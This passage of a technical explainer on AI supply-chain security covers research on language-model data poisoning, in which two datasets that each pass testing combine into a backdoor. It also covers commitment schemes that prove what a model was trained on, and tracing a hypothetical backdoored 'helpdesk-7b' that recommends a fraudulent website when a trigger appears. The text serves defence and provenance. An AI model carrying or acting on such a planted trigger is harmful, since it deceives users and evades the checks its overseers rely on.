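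The experiments roughly agree with this last prediction. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. In some tests, though, unrelated data slightly strengthened the misaligned behaviour, raising its rate from 6.7% to as much as 9.7%.

A safety team that tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two datasets that together create a backdoor. Signing each one wouldn't help, because both signatures would be valid and both test reports accurate. The team has to test a model trained on the mixture, and the provenance record has to list all the datasets with their digests and amounts, so that an investigator can recreate the mixture. The amounts matter because, with 30,000 number lists in total, the model answered in German most often when 30% were poisoned, and never when all of them were.

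Clarke and colleagues made their own poisoned data and used small models, mostly training only a small set of added weights. They didn't test larger models or training from scratch. They suggest removing features that reveal a dataset's source, such as special templates, before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this.

### Proving what was in the training data

Once people know that a document is harmful, they will want to know which models were trained on it, but many developers won't publish their training data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for developers to answer questions about single items while keeping the rest of the dataset secret. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them.

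For helpdesk-7b, it would work like this:

1. The company generates a secret key *sk* and a matching public key. For each conversation *D*, it computes a position *d* = *H*(*F*(*sk*, *D*)). Only someone with the secret key can compute *F*, but anyone with the public key can check a proof that the result is correct.
2. At position *d* in a Merkle tree, it stores *H*(*D*, *r*), where *r* is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the conversation.
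3. It publishes the top digest of the tree and the public key, for example in the AI SBOM.
4. An investigator sends the company a suspicious conversation. The company computes its position and proves that this is the right one.
5. If the conversation is in the training data, the company proves that the tree has an entry there. If not, it proves that the position is empty.

Each conversation has only one valid position in the tree, so the company can't point to an empty position elsewhere. Because the positions look random, the proof reveals nothing useful about neighbouring entries. Building a tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

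Like any method based on digests, this one finds only exact copies, so an investigator would have to ask about every likely variant of the conversation.

A larger problem is that the company builds the tree itself and could leave out the planted conversations. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the proofs mean something only if the commitment covers the data actually used. They discuss three ways to establish this:

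| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | The developer gives a verifier a record of the training that is meant to show how this data produced this model | The verifier has to see all the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that the training was correct without revealing the data | No existing system works for large models at a reasonable cost |
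| Trusted execution environment | The hardware attests which data the training program read | Users have to trust the hardware and the program |

A regulator could verify a transcript, since it might be allowed to see the data and has no reason to help the developer lie. Trusted hardware is the most practical choice for a model the size of helpdesk-7b. PAL\*M already attests a digest of the records a model trains on, and a similar program could build the tree at the same time.

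### Tracing a poisoned dataset to its models

Suppose a customer discovers in November that helpdesk-7b recommends a fraudulent website whenever someone mentions a certain product. The company finds planted conversations in `6ef5…` and wants to recall every affected model. The other models and digests in this example are invented too.

1. **Find copies of the dataset.** The company searches AI SBOMs for datasets derived from `6ef5…` and finds `f07d…`, a copy with corrected spelling.
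2. **Find the models trained on them.** It searches AI SBOMs and provenance records for both digests. This turns up helpdesk-7b and triage-3b, a smaller model that sorts incoming messages.
3. **Find the models built on those.** It searches for records that list either model, or one of its weight files, as a source. It repeats this for every new result until a search finds nothing more.
4. **Find the servers.** It compares the results with the package digests in its deployment logs and alerts customers and other developers.
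5. **Block the models.** Administrators remove the affected digests from the lists of permitted models. If a server accepts anything the company has signed, they have to add a rule that rejects these digests, because the signatures remain valid.

If *A*₀ is the set of models trained on the dataset or its copies, the third step computes:

*A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ together with every model that has a parent in *A*ₖ

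and stops when the set no longer grows. Here, *A*₀ contains two models. The first repetition adds the volunteer's GGUF version of helpdesk-7b and retail-7b, which another company fine-tuned for online shops. The second adds shopmix-7b, which a hobbyist made by merging retail-7b with an unrelated model.

| Model | Link in the records | All links present | retail-7b's base model missing |
|---|---|---|---|
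| helpdesk-7b | Trained on `6ef5…` | Found | Found |
| triage-3b | Trained on `f07d…` | Found | Found |
| GGUF version of helpdesk-7b | Converted from helpdesk-7b's weights | Found | Found |
| retail-7b | Fine-tuned from helpdesk-7b | Found | Missed |
| shopmix-7b | Merged from retail-7b and another model | Found | Missed |

### What one missing link does

If retail-7b's developer left the base model out of its AI SBOM, the search would find only three of the five models. It would miss retail-7b and also shopmix-7b, even though the hobbyist recorded both of shopmix-7b's parents correctly. Everything built on retail-7b would stay in use, and the users would have no reason to suspect a problem.

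A search of the records can trace a model back to a poisoned dataset only if every link between them was recorded. Shopmix-7b is three links away from the poisoned dataset. If each link had an 80% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the search would find such a model only about 51% (0.8³) of the time. In practice, many links are missing. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study that found that dependencies between models are "often implicit and poorly tracked", and most of the records in the study of 97,940 Hugging Face models had no dataset listed.

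A link can also be present but unusable. In the framework by Radanliev and colleagues, the model field contains a SHA-256 digest, but the training-data field only has to describe the source and its access conditions, so a search for `6ef5…` can miss it. Someone also has to collect the records in one place. AIBoMGen creates a separate record for each training job, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking of these records to future work.

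The company should therefore sort models into three groups: affected, unaffected and unresolved. A model is unaffected only if its records are complete all the way back and contain neither dataset. If retail-7b's developer had marked the base model as "unknown" instead of omitting it, the search would have put the model in the unresolved group, and someone could have asked the developer about it. Comparing weights, as modelDNA does, could reveal that retail-7b comes from helpdesk-7b even without the developer's help.

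A model on the recall list may not have the backdoor. Later training on clean data may have weakened it, and merging retail-7b with another model may have diluted it. The company has to test each model separately, because one model's results don't apply to the others. For example, helpdesk-7b might seem harmless after training on the planted conversations, while triage-3b responds to the trigger after training on the same text and many similar clean messages.
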